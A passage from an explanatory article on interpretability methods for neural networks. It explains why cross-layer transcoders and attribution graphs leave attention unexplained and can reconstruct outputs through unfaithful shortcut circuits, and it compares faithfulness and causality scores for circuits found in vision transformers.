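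The cross-layer transcoder keeps every patch separate but leaves attention unexplained. Chatzoudis and colleagues' model still uses CLIP's own attention layers, and their scores compare layers, not individual features. Anthropic's graphs also leave attention unexplained, because they treat the attention weights as given. After "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", a name from earlier in the text. The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. A ViT graph with fixed attention could show that [CLS] received "striped" from a certain patch without explaining why it attended to that patch. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), whose library *CLT-Forge* trains cross-layer transcoders for language models, also list fixed attention as an open problem.

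### The right answer by a different route

A replacement model can reproduce every layer's output and still compute it differently. Suppose a ViT's block 5 combines "striped" and "four-legged" into "striped animal", and block 8 combines that with "mane" to get "zebra". If each property is either 0 or 1, a single feature in layer 5 can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{striped} + \text{four-legged} + \text{mane} - 2),$$

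which is 1 only when all three are present. A cross-layer transcoder can write this result straight into the output of block 8. The reconstruction is perfect, but the graph has lost the step through "striped animal". A sparsity penalty can even encourage such shortcuts if they require fewer active features.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this failure in a small Boolean model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case of this in a real language model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not.

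The exact match between Anthropic's corrected model and the original can't rule this out, because the error terms guarantee that match. A better test is to change a feature in the original model and see whether later features respond as the graph predicts. In the 18-layer model, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both the corrected and the original model, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but they diverged considerably over more layers.

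For ViTs, the closest thing to this test is Kim and colleagues' causality score, which measures how much the later features in a circuit weaken when the earlier ones are switched off. Their circuits for the supervised ViT scored 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. A rival method, adapted from convolutional networks, scored slightly higher on causality (57.2%) but much lower on faithfulness (56.3%, compared with 94.1% for Kim and colleagues' circuits). So one circuit can reproduce the model's answer much better than another without better predicting how its features affect one another.
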